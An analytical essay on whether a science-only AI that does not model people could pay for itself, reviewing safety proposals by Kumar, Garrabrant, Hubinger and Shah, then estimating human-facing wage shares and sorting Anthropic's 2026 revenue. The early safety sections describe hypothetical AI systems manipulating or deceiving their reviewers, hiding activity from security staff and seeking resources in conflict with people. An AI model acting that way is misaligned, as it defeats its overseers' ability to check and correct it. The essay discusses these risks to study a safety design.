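# Whether AI That Does Not Model People Could Pay for Itself

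## What a science-only AI is, and what it would mean for one to pay

The AI products that most people know are general assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT, which their makers sell for any task, from debugging code to drafting a letter of condolence. They learn largely from text that people wrote, and much of their usefulness depends on understanding how people think. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building a narrower, science-only AI, which would do science, mathematics and engineering, and which its developer would keep from modelling people. They hope that a powerful system with no grasp of human psychology would be much worse at deceiving or manipulating the people in charge of it.

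A science-only AI would lose income because it would have to give up human-facing work, meaning work whose quality depends on predicting, understanding or influencing particular people. This includes customer service, advice, persuasion, management and a good deal of writing. Income from the remaining work, or other funding, would have to cover the system's costs. The researchers who worked out the idea between 2019 and 2021 argued mostly about safety and gave no figures for income.

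### The case against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant made the case in early 2019, in a post called *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant was a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They used "human model" to mean anything an AI learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and also any attempt to imitate human thought. A plainer definition works better for judging what an AI can sell: a human model is any internal representation that lets an AI predict what people think, want or will do. A system that learns to answer customers' emails well will probably have one, even if nobody put it there on purpose.

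Kumar and Garrabrant worried most about checking an AI's work. Suppose engineers ask a powerful system to design the mass transit of a new city, try it on invented data first, and find the plans convincing. A plan that looks good is probably good if the system has learned only about transit. But if the system also has an accurate model of the reviewers, it may have found a plan that suits them better than it suits the city, and they could not tell the difference. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, compares human approval to a test set, the data that engineers hold back to check a trained model. The check is independent only if the system has not already optimised for it. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting and rebuilding flawed versions until one passes, they are also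 selecting for designs that fool them, though more weakly.

They also worried about ordinary software bugs. If a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, the damage is likely to be worse when the objective refers to human preferences than when it refers to solving puzzles. A good psychological model makes it easier for a system to find loopholes that security staff overlook, hide activity from them or persuade them. A system that predicts people accurately also needs few changes to steer them. Two other reasons were more speculative. A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts goal-directed beings might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They thought this last possibility added only a small risk, and they did not present the list as decisive.

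### What Hubinger proposed

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools to make sure that it is not representing anything outside its sandbox. Transparency tools are methods for working out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals. The sandbox is a limit on subject matter rather than the sealed machine that the word usually means in computing. The model may represent proteins and proofs, for example, but not the laboratory staff.

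Hubinger, who also worked at MIRI, did not claim that the limit alone makes the system safe. He expected the best possible STEM AI to have aims that put it in conflict with people, since more resources and control help with almost any goal. A model that considers only permitted subjects could also create another model that considers the forbidden ones. He proposed either preventing the model from running any goal-directed search of its own or ensuring that any such search takes into account only the immediate answer, not later consequences. He hoped either condition would be easier to enforce in a system without human models.

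He then asked whether anyone would want to build it, and split that question into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a safer kind of AI can be trained at a cost comparable to that of its rivals. He described this as whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for, including filling the economic niches they have in mind.

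Machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and on protein folding (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence), but he could not tell how well the training methods would scale on hard scientific problems compared with language.

On performance, he called the confinement to STEM problems "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", because it could massively limit what the system is good for. But he also thought that work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could yield economic gains that "easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI", and help cure major illnesses. Someone who wants advanced AI for those gains might therefore find STEM AI a perfectly acceptable substitute.

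That second half is the most optimistic claim anyone has written about the proposal's economics, but it includes no estimate. It is also about gains to the economy rather than a developer's income. Economists use "appropriability" for the share of an innovation's value that its maker can keep as income, and "spillover" for the share that goes to customers, rivals and the public. A cure for a common disease could be worth trillions to patients and still earn the company whose AI found it too little to cover its computing bill.

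Hubinger noted that a system that must not think about people cannot help to align later AI systems with what people want. He considered STEM AI the only one of the eleven proposals with this defect. STEM AI might even do harm, by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. A charity that wanted to fund safety work would have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit.

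### Shah's objection, and the replies

In a comment on the 2019 post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was at DeepMind by 2021, raised the objection that bears most directly on money. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, he argued, and the system needs information about people's wishes to find the behaviour they want. Each bit of that information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one from a million takes about twenty bits, and the real number of candidates is vastly larger. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little side effect" supplies only a few bits. The system also has to interpret those bits correctly. Shah feared that a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce an AI that never does anything.

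On this view, the most useful AI is the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most bits of information about what people want, and behaves sensibly where it is still unsure. But a system with that much correct information about people's wishes understands them very well, so it has a human model and all the dangers that go with one. Removing the model would also remove the information, which would limit how well the system could perform in many domains. He illustrated this with the gap between Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as it was then, and Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

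Shah granted that engineers could probably build AI without human models, but he saw a strategic problem, because whoever built it would have to get by with a worse product. He described two situations in which a developer could do so. Very strong global coordination could keep everyone from building the more useful kind. Or a single developer, or a group with shared aims, could get so far ahead that its system carries out what safety researchers call a pivotal act, a step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. The developer would then have no competitor to fear. He thought such a lead particularly unlikely. A pivotal act would also be hard to plan, because an AI without human models could not predict how society would react to anything it did. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI only for some powerful technology. Shah had no firm view on coordination,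 though he guessed that others were pessimistic about it.

Shah's argument is strongest when the hard part of a job is finding out what the customer wants, and weaker when the task comes with its own test. For example, a proof checker can test a proof, and an experiment can test a predicted protein shape. People supply the necessary information once, when they write the specification, and the AI can use it without a theory of their minds. Shah made a partial exception for systems with formal specifications, but expected even those to have limited uses. The importance of that exception depends on how much valuable work comes with such a test, which one can try to measure.

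Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question again in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant argued that a restricted system need not be as useful as an unrestricted one. It has to do enough within its limits to get the world past the most dangerous period, and he gave that a small but non-negligible chance. As an example, he offered a plan he called silly, in which the AI invents brain-scanning technology and turns Jupiter into a computer, on which a vast hierarchy of simulated people works out the rest. He accepted such a small chance of success because the limit might be enforceable. An overseer might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, which seemed to him far easier than telling honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking about them.

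Shah agreed that AI can beat people at particular scientific tasks without modelling them, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But he would have bet against getting good general scientific reasoning that way, because a system that cannot learn reasoning from people has to discover it through something like evolution, and copying people is much easier. The main alternative is for AI to learn over many rounds from human experts who have AI helpers. Judging the two approaches as complete plans, he guessed off the cuff that this one was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, since he thought the degree to which an AI models people depends mostly on the task a developer trains it for.

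A reader of Bensinger's transcript complained that nobody had mentioned money, and asked why competing companies would use any of these methods instead of whatever gives the best results soonest and most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about those incentives and probably agreed roughly on their strength. He imagined Garrabrant would say that they are hard to overcome and that every plan has some hard step. This exchange took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so neither man could have checked what the public would pay for a general assistant.

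### Three readings of the restriction

People who talk about AI without human models can mean quite different products:

- (a) The developer trains the system on no data about people.
- (b) The developer allows such data, then checks the system for the ability to model people and removes it.
- (c) The developer trains any model it likes, and sells it only for scientific uses.

Hubinger's STEM AI combines (a) with the checking part of (b).

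Reading (a) keeps the most safety. Reviewers can trust their own approval more, because a system that has never encountered people starts with little knowledge it could use to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a virtual world much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Some information about people would still get in, since a puzzle reveals something about its designer and nobody can fully specify a transit system without mentioning passengers. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude most of the scientific literature, because authors argue at length with other authors. The protection may also fade as capability grows. Shah considered the STEM approach lower-risk for a system somewhat smarter than people but much more frightening for one vastly smarter, which might seek resources, notice that people control them, and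 learn about people quickly.

Under reading (b) the benefits are the same if the check works. If it fails, the developer wrongly trusts a system that contains an undetected model of humans. Garrabrant sketches a method borrowed from work on fair credit scoring, in which engineers test whether the last layer of a network reveals an applicant's race and train the network until it does not. A developer of science-only AI would do the same for information about people, using a much better technique. In 2021 he thought that twenty years of hard work might perhaps make it possible to distinguish a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people.

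Reading (c) gives the least protection. The model can still predict its reviewers, so their approval is no longer independent evidence, and it could still manipulate them. The remaining benefits are that fewer members of the public talk to it and its maker has less commercial reason to train it to be charming or persuasive. New management could undo both by changing the terms of sale.

### Three tests of whether it pays

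The phrase "could pay for itself" is just as imprecise. Let *R* be the income a system earns over its commercial life, before something better replaces it. Let *C* be the cost of running it for customers over that time, mainly computing power and staff. Let *F* be the fixed training cost, which is the research and training spending that comes before the first sale and does not grow with sales.

The weakest standard is the running-cost test, *R* > *C*. A system that passes is worth running once it exists, though someone else may have had to pay to create it. The training-cost test requires *R* − *C* ≥ *F*, where *F* is the cost of training a system on the scale of the leading models of the day. The scale matters because a small, cheap scientific program might pass easily but would not substitute for the powerful systems that worry safety researchers. The investor test is the strongest. It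 requires the return on each dollar of training, (*R* − *C*)/*F*, to be at least as high as for a general assistant, after allowing for risk and for how long investors must wait.

These standards are far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose training costs $2 billion and running the system costs $1 billion. An income of $1.5 billion would cover the running costs but only a quarter of the training cost. An income of $4 billion would cover both and leave the developer a profit of $1 billion. But if a general assistant with the same costs would take in $9 billion, its profit would be $6 billion, and an investor free to choose would fund the assistant instead.

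A policymaker needs to know which test a system fails because that determines how much support would cost. A single $1.5 billion grant towards training closes the gap for the developer with $1.5 billion of income. The developer with $4 billion doesn't need a grant, but it does need either owners who will accept a lower return than they could get elsewhere or rules that lower the return on the alternative.

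The choice of reading also changes the sums. Reading (a) could raise *F*, because the developer gives up human text as an inexpensive source of training. Under reading (b), the developer pays for the checking and removal, and the model may lose some scientific skill in the process. Reading (c) reduces *R* without changing *F*, so it fails the investor test almost by definition, because the same model, with the same training bill, is sold to fewer buyers. The maker of a general assistant can sell to laboratories too, and benefits from economies of scope, the savings from serving several markets with one product. Reading (c) could pass the test only if buyers paid extra for the restriction or a law closed the other markets.

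The assessment therefore begins with how much paid work a science-only AI could do and what buyers of AI pay for now. It then covers the value of automated research and the share of that value a developer can keep, using real companies in drugs, materials, chip design and software to check both. It ends by comparing the likely income with the cost of training, and any shortfall with the subsidies, mandates and agreements that might cover it.

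## Measuring how much paid work depends on dealing with people

Governments publish wages by occupation, but almost every occupation mixes dealing with people and other work. To estimate how much of an economy's wage bill pays for human-facing work, one has to look inside each job, decide how much of it depends on people, and add up the results. Let *N* be the number of workers in an occupation, *w* their average pay and *h* the human-facing share of their work. The share for the whole economy is then

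*H* = Σ(*N* × *w* × *h*) / Σ(*N* × *w*),

where Σ means adding up over all occupations. Official statistics supply *N* and *w*. The difficulty is *h*.

### What O\*NET records

The usual starting point is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network. It surveys workers in each occupation about their tasks and the skills they need. Researchers can measure human-facing work using either the survey's data on skills or its data on tasks.

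The economist David Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), took the skills route. He averaged four O\*NET items:

- coordination, or adjusting one's actions to those of others
- negotiation, or bringing people together to reconcile differences
- persuasion, or getting others to change their minds or behaviour
- social perceptiveness, or noticing how others react and understanding why

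Social perceptiveness is nearly the same thing as modeling people, and persuasion and negotiation are hard to do well without such a model. It is less clear that coordination requires one, because a scheduling program adjusts to other people's actions without modeling what they think.

The ratings have no natural unit. A job that scores six for persuasion does not need twice as much of it as one that scores three. Deming therefore converted the scores to percentile ranks, using the American workforce of 1980 as the baseline. Ranks can show which jobs need more social skill and whether those jobs are growing, but they can't show what share of a job is social.

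An analyst can use task data to calculate what percentage of a job is human-facing. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file lists the duties of each occupation and labels them core or supplemental. It had 19,265 rows in release 27.3. The analyst marks each task as human-facing or not, then weights it by its importance rating. But the marking is a matter of judgement, and the survey samples can be small. For one sales occupation, 47 to 49 workers answered about each task.

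### What Deming found

Deming wanted to explain why demand for highly skilled technical workers had stalled in the United States. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew by 1.33 percentage points as a share of the workforce in the two decades before 2000. Between 2000 and 2012 they shrank by 0.12 points, while other managerial and professional jobs grew by 2.87 points. The fastest growers included managers, teachers, nurses and lawyers, who all deal with people constantly.

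His explanation is a model in which colleagues trade tasks much as countries trade goods. Each worker is better at some tasks than others, so two workers produce more if they specialise and swap, but every swap loses some value to misunderstanding and coordination. *S* is the fraction of the value that survives a swap, and θ measures how unevenly the workers' abilities are spread across tasks. Both workers do some tasks for themselves because swapping them isn't worth the loss, and the share of such tasks is −ln(*S*)/θ. With *S* at two thirds and θ at 1, that share is 41%. It falls to 20% if θ doubles, or to 11% if θ stays at 1 and the pair get on better, raising *S* to 0.9. In this model, social skill is whatever raises *S*, and it pays best in unpredictable jobs, where θ is high.

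A worker with great technical ability and a low *S* does too many tasks alone. A science-only AI might have the same problem, since colleagues would find it hard to hand work to it and take work back, and that would lower its price even for technical jobs. But Deming also interprets *S* as the chance that a worker correctly tells a colleague what she is good at, and good documentation can do that for software that doesn't model people.

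To test the model, Deming divided occupations by whether they ranked above or below the median for mathematics and for social skill. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs high in social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of the workforce, of which 7.2 points came from jobs that were also high in mathematics. Jobs high in mathematics but low in social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages in those jobs rose by only about 5.9% over the period, compared with about 26% in jobs that demanded both skills. This suggests that a shortage of qualified technical staff did not cause the fall, since employers facing a shortage should have bid up pay. Jobs high in social skill also grew when he left out management, health care and education.

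He then compared two surveys that follow young Americans into work, looking at people aged 25 to 33. In the earlier group, people one standard deviation more sociable than average earned 2.0% more. In the group that reached those ages between 2004 and 2012, the premium was 3.7%. The premium for cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1% but was still about four times the premium for sociability. Sociability means how outgoing people said they were, which is a crude measure of skill at understanding others and may understate the premium for that skill.

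Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same two surveys and found that the premium rose mainly among college-educated workers. If so, pay for social skill has grown mostly in professional jobs, and much less in jobs like telephone support that people tend to think of first when they imagine AI dealing with the public.

None of these results gives a value for *H*. A wage premium is the extra pay a worker gets for having somewhat more of a skill than another worker, and a rising employment share is measured for whole jobs rather than the tasks within them.

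### Two jobs taken apart

The jobs of customer service representative and mechanical engineer illustrate the tasks route. Under the strict threshold, a task counts only if doing it well depends mainly on understanding, persuading or managing particular people. Under the loose threshold, any task that involves an exchange with another person also counts, including giving instructions, coordinating colleagues and taking a payment. Writing a technical recommendation doesn't count under either threshold.

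O\*NET lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. Four pass the strict threshold: conferring with customers, contacting them about enquiries and claims, resolving their complaints, and selling them extra services. The loose threshold adds collecting payments, referring grievances to other departments, and gathering the facts behind a complaint. The other six are mostly clerical, such as keeping records, filling in forms, and comparing returned goods with invoices.

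For the engineer, O\*NET's *Mechanical Engineers* lists 28 tasks. Only technical customer service, supervising staff and soliciting new business pass the strict threshold. Nine more pass the loose one:

- conferring with other staff
- directing changes to products
- overseeing installation and repair
- assisting drafters
- telling designers about customers' problems
- submitting bids
- coordinating production
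- directing work on renewable energy equipment
- coordinating maintenance

The remaining sixteen include reading blueprints, diagnosing failures and testing designs.

O\*NET gives a 2025 median pay figure for customer service representatives, and TCWGlobal, a staffing firm, quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 pay figure for mechanical engineers.

| | Customer service representative | Mechanical engineer |
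|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed | 13 | 28 |
| Human-facing, strict threshold | 4 (31%) | 3 (11%) |
| Human-facing, loose threshold | 7 (54%) | 12 (43%) |
| Median annual pay | $44,770 | $104,110 |
| Pay for human-facing tasks, strict | $13,800 | $11,200 |
| Pay for human-facing tasks, loose | $24,100 | $44,600 |

These percentages treat all tasks as equal. Weighting the engineer's tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings barely changes the engineer's percentages, giving 10% and 41%, whereas loosening the threshold roughly quadruples the engineer's share. Because the engineer is paid more, under the loose threshold the engineer earns almost twice as much as the customer service representative for dealing with people, although it is a smaller part of the engineer's job.

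An occupation's contribution to *H* is the pay per worker for human-facing tasks multiplied by the number of workers. About 2.8 million Americans worked as customer service representatives in 2024. Assuming each earned the median wage, they earned about $126 billion in total, of which $39 billion paid for human-facing tasks under the strict threshold and $68 billion under the loose one.

A strict share of 31% looks too low for a job that consists of serving customers. It is low partly because the job includes other work. Virginia Career VIEW's *Customer Service Representatives*, a careers page that republishes O\*NET data, lists record-keeping, billing and form-filling among the core tasks. But the share also counts tasks rather than hours. O\*NET lists "confer with customers" as one task out of thirteen, however long it takes, and every representative surveyed used the telephone every day.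 If the four strict tasks took up 70% of the working day, the strict share would be 70% by time but still 31% by number of tasks.

Measuring contact instead of tasks would make things worse. Virginia Career VIEW gives customer service representatives 97 out of 100 for contact with others. Among mechanical engineers, 74% told O\*NET that they were in constant contact with other people, and another 25% said they were most of the time. A contact measure would therefore classify both jobs as almost entirely human-facing. But engineers talk mostly about machines, and their importance ratings differ by activity: 79 out of 100 for communicating with colleagues, 42 for resolving conflicts and negotiating, and 31 for selling to or influencing others.

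### A range for the whole economy

Deming divided occupations at the 1980 median, so about half of that year's workers were in the more social occupations by definition. Adding the 11.8-point increase he found brings the share to about 62% of American workers by 2012. This estimate is rough because it includes all the pay in those jobs, even pay for paperwork, and because it depends on where he drew the line. If he had drawn it at the 70th percentile, the 1980 share would have been 30%.

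Suppose the more social occupations have the same share of human-facing tasks as the customer service representative, and all other occupations have the same share as the engineer. Human-facing work then makes up about 23% of the total under the strict threshold and 50% under the loose one. A quarter to a half of wages is therefore a reasonable working range, but a rough one, because it uses two occupations to represent the whole economy and 2012 employment to represent wages today. Managers and teachers probably spend more of their time dealing with people than the customer service list suggests, while lorry drivers and cleaners probably spend less than the engineer. If the tasks that meet the strict threshold took up 70% of the working day in the more social occupations, as in the telephone example, the strict figure would rise from 23% to 47%. Marking all 19,265 task statements under both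 thresholds and weighting them by hours and pay would give a much better estimate.

### Why the rest is not the market for a science-only AI

Much of the paid work outside this range is physical, such as driving, lifting and cleaning, and much of the rest is clerical, so subtracting the range from 100% would overstate the work that a science-only AI could sell. The six tasks left over from the customer service job include checking insurance policies and completing change-of-address forms, and none of them is science, mathematics or engineering. The estimate also does not cover how much employers spend on research staff, which matters for valuing automated research, or whether programmers can work without modelling users.

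The marking includes some tasks that don't require a model of people and misses some that do. Two engineers who confer about a broken pump need to exchange facts about the pump, and a system with no human model could supply most of them. An engineer writing performance requirements for a new product can work alone and still fail by misjudging what its users will do with it, but the strict threshold leaves that task out because nobody else is present.

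Hours also don't measure value. A representative may spend most of the week answering routine questions and earn the company most of its money in one conversation that keeps a large customer. It may even be impossible to divide a wage into a social part and a technical part. In the older of Deming's two surveys, across all working ages, cognitive and social skill together raised pay by more than the sum of their separate effects. An engineer who can explain a design to a client is paid for the combination, and there is no single correct way to divide the extra pay between the two skills.

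Wages are also a doubtful guide to what developers can charge for AI. Deming thought social skill had become more valuable partly because computers were still very poor at simulating human interaction. That was fair in 2017, but general assistants now answer customers' questions, and the price of such work may fall as they do more of it. O\*NET lists customer service as an occupation officially projected to shrink between 2024 and 2034, although it gives no cause. Wages might therefore overstate the income a developer would lose by giving up human-facing work.

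A single step that needs a person can hold up an otherwise technical job. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster, the whole job can become at most 1/*f* times faster, however much the rest speeds up (Amdahl's law). If the engineer's task shares are treated as shares of time, a science-only AI could make the job at most about nine times faster under the strict threshold and 2.3 times faster under the loose one. The employer also still has to pay someone to deal with clients and staff. The limit on speed is serious where technical steps alternate with steps that need a person, for instance when a client has to approve each revision before the next one can begin. It matters less where an employer can reorganise the work so that one engineer handles the clients for ten projects while the system works on all the designs.

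## Finding out what buyers of AI pay for now

Wages are a guide to what employers pay people to do. There was much less public evidence of what customers pay for AI to do until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An S-1 contains the accounts and warnings a company must give the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic was the first stand-alone developer of leading AI models to list its shares.

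A lot of Anthropic's income seems to come from software, which casts some doubt on the idea that most of the money in AI comes from human-facing work. But a science-only AI would have to give up clerical work as well as human-facing work, and it might not be able to write commercial software. On rough assumptions, it would miss out on between a third and two thirds of Anthropic's revenue if it could sell software, and nearly all of it if it could not.

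### Anthropic's income

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. Revenue grew to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An amended filing on 2 November reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

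Businesses supply most of this money. Before the public filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put their share at roughly 80%. Most revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes. The rest comes from subscriptions. Anthropic sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

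A few very large buyers have a big effect on the totals. Five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. At least a quarter of revenue would count as software if all five made coding tools, or as human-facing if they all ran call centres. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of the year, so Anthropic often reaches the people who use its models through a reseller.

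Anthropic divides its products into three parts, which Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, describes:

- The Claude Platform gives other companies direct access to the models, so that they can build their own tools.
- Claude Code is an agent that plans, writes, tests and debugs software.
- Claude Cowork is an agent for office work, which reads files and operates applications. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging it with the Claude chatbot.

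Claude Code is the only product whose revenue is easy to sort by whether the work requires modeling people. Revenue from the Claude Platform is harder to sort because the platform can run both a retailer's customer service bot and an engineering firm's design tool, and Anthropic can charge them the same price per token.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the recent growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. That does not show how much each use contributes, but ordinary office users seem to bring in little individually. According to Rijo, users of Claude Enterprise (the plan for organisations) who do not write code account for less than $75 a month each on average. At that rate, it would take more than 7.5 million of them to supply a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The $75 figure does not cover automated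 office work that companies run through the Claude Platform, where one program can send as many requests as thousands of employees.

### Claude Code, and the coding it leaves out

In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $2.5 billion. That was about 18% of the company's total run rate of $14 billion. A later note from PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, still gave the figure as $2.5 billion "and growing", and credited Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding.

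Dividing that $2.5 billion by a more recent total would be a mistake, because Claude Code's revenue may have grown since. Third-quarter revenue works out at about $68 billion a year, so if Claude Code had kept its 18% share, its run rate would have reached about $12 billion. Its share could also have risen or fallen. Anthropic told investors that Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, had spread faster than Claude Code did at the same stage, so office work may be catching up. The company's growth has also slowed. Second-quarter revenue was 2.4 times that of the first quarter, but third-quarter revenue was only about 1.5 times that of the second. Understanding AI, a newsletter, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the other products is nearing saturation, which would matter a good deal to a science-only AI that depended on selling software.

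The 18% leaves out coding done through the API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. A firm that builds its own coding assistant on Claude pays Anthropic by the token, and those payments are not counted under Claude Code. So the true share for software is higher, perhaps much higher.

There is a smaller error in the other direction, because people also use Claude Code for work that isn't programming. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions over seven months and found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while users turned towards deploying and running code, analysing data and writing documents that contain no code. Some of this work would suit a science-only AI well. In its S-1, Anthropic showcases NASA engineers who used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars.

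### What ChatGPT's subscribers pay

Most users of OpenAI's ChatGPT do not subscribe. The blogger Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom 50 million, or about 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers. At $10 to $20 a month, which he gives as a typical price, those subscribers would bring in $500 million to $1 billion a month. Anthropic brought in an average of about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026, mostly from businesses.

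This estimate covers only part of OpenAI's income. It excludes sales to businesses, any subscribers on more expensive plans and any advertising, so it can't be used to calculate the human-facing share of OpenAI's revenue. It does show that a vast number of people can talk to an assistant every week without producing a proportionate income. If a developer sells advertising to earn more from those who don't subscribe, that income is human-facing because advertisers pay to influence people, and a science-only AI would have no such audience to offer them.

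Willison thinks both companies have found that customers will pay well for agents that write code and do general office tasks. His evidence is that both released new models in April at higher API prices and took steps to make large customers pay those prices instead of getting the steep discounts they had before. A company that can raise prices usually has strong demand. But both were also planning to sell shares to the public, as Willison acknowledges, which gave them another reason to want higher revenue quickly.

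### Why shares of conversations are not shares of revenue

Developers can also classify conversations by subject and count how many concern writing, advice, coding or science. Those counts are useful for learning what people do with an assistant, but they are a poor guide to what the developer earns. If *nᵢ* is the number of conversations of type *i* and *rᵢ* is the average income from each, that type's share of revenue is

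*nᵢrᵢ* / Σ(*n* × *r*).

A count of conversations supplies only *n*, and *r* varies enormously.

Suppose 95 of every 100 conversations are requests for advice or help with writing, and the other five are coding jobs. If each advice or writing conversation brings in one cent and each coding job brings in a dollar, the first group earns 95 cents and coding earns $5, so coding is 5% of conversations and 84% of revenue. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap of this kind. Free users pay nothing, however often they ask for advice. A coding agent may read and rewrite many files to finish one job, and the customer pays for each token. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger models, which customers are more likely to choose for difficult work.

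The growth in spending by existing customers fits this explanation. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. That increase seems much more likely to have come from companies giving agents longer jobs and running more of them than from employees asking nine times as many questions.

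Anthropic's study of Claude Code comes closer to measuring money. It compared the tasks in each session with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. But that value is what a customer might have paid a freelancer for the work, and Anthropic may have earned only a small part of it.

Someone with a $20 monthly subscription may use it to ask about both a dispute with a landlord and a differential equation. As with the engineer's wage, there is no correct way to divide the fee between the two uses. If the subscriber would cancel without the legal advice, the seller of a science-only AI would lose the whole $20.

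### Sorting the revenue

Personal advice, customer service bots, marketing and advertising are clearly human-facing uses. Mathematics, engineering calculations and the analysis of laboratory data are clearly technical. Three kinds of income are harder to classify.

Software is the largest category. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a precise specification, but a shopping app succeeds only if customers find it easy to use. Whether an AI needs to model people to write commercial software is a separate question, so the calculation below gives a result for each answer.

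Office work also mixes tasks that require insight into people's minds, such as replying to an angry client, with tasks that don't, such as matching invoices to payments. A science-only AI would earn no income from either kind, since it does no clerical work.

The last disputed item is revenue from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms of service. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic said these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model an immense number of times and trains its own model on the answers. Rivals might also pay to copy a science-only AI, but they would have fewer abilities to copy. The choice of category for this revenue changes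 the totals by at most seven percentage points.

Businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A rough calculation can count the other 20% as lost, although some individual subscribers certainly pay for technical help. If Claude Code's 18% of revenue is all business income and all software, other sales to businesses make up 62%, an unknown part of which is also software. The share from science and engineering outside software is set at 5% of all revenue, which is a placeholder rather than a measurement.

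| Share of other business sales that is software | Software as a share of all revenue | Revenue forgone if the AI can sell software | Revenue forgone if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 77% | 95% |
| A quarter | 33% | 62% | 95% |
| Half | 49% | 46% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 64% | 31% | 95% |
| All except science and engineering | 75% | 20% | 95% |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic limits. The top row would mean that no company writes software through the API, and the bottom row that no company uses Claude for customer service or office work. The three middle rows give a working range of about 31% to 62% if a science-only AI can sell software. On that range, such an AI would have kept between $13 billion and $23 billion of Anthropic's $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it could not sell software, it would have kept about $1.7 billion.

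Whether most AI revenue is human-facing therefore depends mainly on whether software counts as human-facing. If it does, the premise is almost certainly true of Anthropic. If it doesn't, human-facing work can be a majority of Anthropic's revenue only if software makes up less than about 44% of the other business sales and clerical work is a small part of the rest. That is possible, but less likely because office users who don't write code spend little. OpenAI may well be different, because it has so many consumer subscribers.

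These ranges assume that customers would keep buying technical work from a supplier that sold them nothing else, but many might not. More than half of the customers that bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year used both the Claude Platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A company that wants one contract for its programmers and its sales staff would have a reason to avoid a science-only AI even if the programmers liked it. The makers of general assistants would also still compete for the technical work, so a new developer could not expect to win all of it.

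The mix of spending could also change, since buyers have only begun to spend. Fried reports that about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that in the third quarter Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses. A better scientific system might attract money from research budgets that hardly appear in these accounts. If science and engineering outside software were 10% of revenue instead of 5%, a developer that could not sell software would have had $3.3 billion over the nine months instead of $1.7 billion. The same change would add only five percentage points to the share of revenue kept by a developer that could sell software.

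## Comparing the value of automated research with that of other automated work

Little of Anthropic's revenue has come from research budgets so far, so hopes that a science-only AI could pay for itself depend largely on what automated research might be worth later. Hubinger thought automated research could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have all made similar claims about science.

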